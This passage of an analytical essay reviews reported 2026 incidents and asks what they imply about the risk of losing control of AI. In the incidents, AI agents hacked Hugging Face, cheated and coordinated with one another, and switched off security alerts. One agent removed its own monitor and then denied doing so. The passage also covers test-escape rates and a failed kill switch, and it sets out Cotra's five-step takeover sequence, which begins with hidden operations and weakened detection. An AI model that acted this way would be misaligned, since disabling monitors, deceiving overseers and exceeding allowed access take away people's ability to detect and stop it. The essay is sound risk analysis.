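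The test's poor isolation explains only how the agents could reach Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report points to training as the reason they attacked it, since training had inadvertently taught the models to cheat and to communicate with one another. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* says the company concluded that alignment (getting a system to pursue the goals its developers intend) had failed as much as security had. In one sense this is an ordinary engineering fault, since people caused it and may be able to correct it, but it is also the kind of fault that people who warn about loss of control had predicted.

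Two incidents in October are harder to attribute to hacking tests, because the agents were doing routine programming inside OpenAI. One was told not to send messages on the workplace chat system, and treated that instruction as permission to switch off alerts meant for the security team. The other removed its own monitor while copying some code, then told the programmer that it hadn't. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* quotes the company as having no "satisfying explanation". Two cases aren't enough to tell whether the agents were overzealous, careless or had some tendency to avoid monitoring.

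Test results also show some sign of improvement. Business Today reports that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, while a Mythos model had reportedly done so in 25%. If the tests were comparable, Anthropic prevented most of these attempts in a newer model, as Barnett and colleagues would predict. But a 1.5% rate would still mean 150 attempts in 10,000 runs, and companies run far more than 10,000 agents.

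### Could people stop them?

OpenAI did not stop the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons the investigators could not determine. OpenAI noticed something unusual only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

AISI did better, ending every run and isolating the machines within an hour of its first alert, although the agents' unauthorised activity had begun three days earlier.

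OpenAI's incident of 20 September tested the stopping mechanism more directly. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes of an agent getting past its internet restrictions, and a person acknowledged the alarm three minutes later. The automatic kill switch then failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers ended it by hand.

None of these disclosures describes an agent that people could not stop once they noticed it and acted. The evidence for the third claim is therefore evidence of slow detection and unreliable equipment. That is reassuring as long as people do notice. The October cases matter more than their damage suggests because an agent that disables its monitor, for whatever reason, removes the means of alerting people to stop it.

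OpenAI says the protections on its public products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe. If so, those products were better protected than the company's own research systems, which held its most capable models.

The critics' explanations have different implications for whether people can keep control. If Khlaaf is right that basic precautions are enough, companies can stay in control by taking them, and the danger is that they will skip them to stay ahead. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that even flawless management cannot prevent every accident in a complex system. It compares the July attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control, disabled about a tenth of the computers on the internet and led to the first national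 team for responding to computer emergencies. The article concludes that society should expect such accidents, learn from them and build the means to respond. This is sensible advice for accidents that people can survive, but it doesn't answer anyone who thinks that people might not survive one of them.

### More than halfway to a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She is describing distance, not probability, starting from the cheating that researchers had publicly documented six months earlier, when single agents altered a test or opened an answer file they weren't supposed to see. She thinks the July attack was further from those cases than from a takeover.

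Her view rests on four changes: many more agents were involved, they cooperated, they pursued a longer and more ambitious project, and they tried to hide evidence. Another jump of that size, she argues, could lead to this sequence:

1. Agents set up a hidden operation inside an AI company.
2. They weaken the systems that are supposed to detect it.
3. They draw in newer and more capable models as the company develops them.
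4. The company hands more of its work to these systems, until they control its operations and research.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on the same systems, which can then seize power by force.

Cotra expects agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, by the end of February 2027. Some readers thought she was predicting a takeover by then, and she added an explanation to her post.

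She knows the evidence better than almost anyone outside OpenAI, and the facts behind her four changes are in the published report. But nobody knows how far July's attack was from a takeover, so nobody can say what fraction of the distance has been covered. Going from one cheating agent to 1,200 may be a small part of it if the later steps are much harder. Those steps also depend as much on people as on machines, since companies and armies would have to keep handing over important work to systems that had already attacked someone.

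Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly criticises scenarios in which people gradually lose power to AI. He thinks they show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas history suggests that people would organise, resist and change course. The reaction to July's events supports him. Within ten weeks, OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and members of Congress had introduced bills about shutting AI systems down. Cotra would presumably reply that people can't resist what they haven't noticed. She points out that July's agents made little effort to hide from human investigators, and doubts the next warning will be as clear.

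No incident supports the fourth claim, about catastrophe. The agents didn't kill anyone, gain lasting control of anything or survive a determined attempt to remove them.

### When AI does the research

People who expect a catastrophe soon usually base that expectation on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. If that went fast enough, developers would have little time to correct faults like those of July. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* describes Amodei's fear that machines' abilities would increasingly exceed what people can control.

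Anthropic said in September that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But people still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude had led.

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace this way would require eliminating half of the work. Claude also helps people with the tasks they lead themselves, so the true effect could be larger. Anthropic's analysis found no sustained doubling of the pace. METR later estimated that one measure of progress at the company was rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, which is close to a doubling, but the estimate was very uncertain.

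Whether self-improvement runs away depends on how much each advance speeds up research compared with how much harder the next advance is to find. Suppose the first doubling of AI's ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast.

| Research needed for each further doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times as much as the last | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
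| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times as much | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the first row, the doublings come ever faster, and an unlimited number of them would fit within four years. Shortages of chips and electricity, and experiments that take a fixed time to run, would slow the doublings long before then. In the last row, progress slows even as AI does a growing share of the research. The share of work that AI leads therefore can't show which row describes the real world. To find out, researchers would need to measure how much faster discoveries arrive when money, staff and computing power stay the same, but companies have been increasing all three.

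In September, more than 20 researchers warned in a paper that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI would automate months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame. One reason for caution is that the models failed to design useful tests for METR, which suggests that choosing what to study was still a weakness. Automated research has begun, but whether it will lead to self-sustaining acceleration depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

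### How far should an incident move an estimate?

Suppose someone thought before July that there was a 2% chance of a permanent loss of control. Suppose also that an incident like the one at Hugging Face is three times as likely if that danger is real as if it isn't, say 60% against 20%. Imagine 1,000 worlds that looked the same before July. The danger is real in 20 of them, and 12 of those have the incident. It isn't real in the other 980, but 196 of those have the incident too. So among the 208 worlds with an incident, the danger is real in 12:

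12 / (12 + 196) ≈ 0.058

The estimate should rise from 2% to about 6%, a large change that still leaves about a 94% chance that the danger isn't real. Both inputs are open to dispute, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Estimate before the incident | Equally likely either way | 3 times likelier if the danger is real | 10 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2% | 2% | 6% | 17% |
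| 20% | 20% | 43% | 71% |

Newport in effect uses the first column of results, because he thinks a careless hacking test would produce such an incident whether or not AI will ever escape control. Cotra's surprise at her findings suggests a much higher ratio. They also seem to start from different estimates. Two people can therefore read the same report, reason correctly and end up disagreeing more than before, as the rows for 0.1% and 20% show.

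How much the incident should change someone's estimate of the risk of losing control also depends on what they already expected. A person who took it for granted that agents would break rules and reach real systems has learned little from seeing them do it, and should change their estimate only slightly. Someone who had given those two claims together a one-in-three chance, and now accepts both, should roughly triple their estimate. The incident provides much less evidence about whether people could stop a system that was hiding from them, or whether it could then do irreparable harm.

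Counting related incidents as separate evidence can also mislead. If each of five disclosures tripled the odds, an estimate of 2% would rise to 83%. But these five are closer to one piece of evidence than to five, because the cases shared causes, such as careless internet access and tasks that agents couldn't complete, and companies found several of them only because events in July had prompted them to look.

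Other events are hardly evidence of loss of control. When technical failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator in November, the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought superintelligence might be responsible. He also said he was 98% sure the failures weren't cyberattacks. The causes were a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation of a router. Such failures happen every year and would do so even if AI posed no danger.

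Evidence about the later claims would be more informative than another break-in. Newport's explanation would no longer be enough if agents kept a hidden operation running inside a company after engineers had tried to remove it. Cotra should lower her estimate if independent testers gave much more capable agents every opportunity to keep such an operation running and caught them each time.
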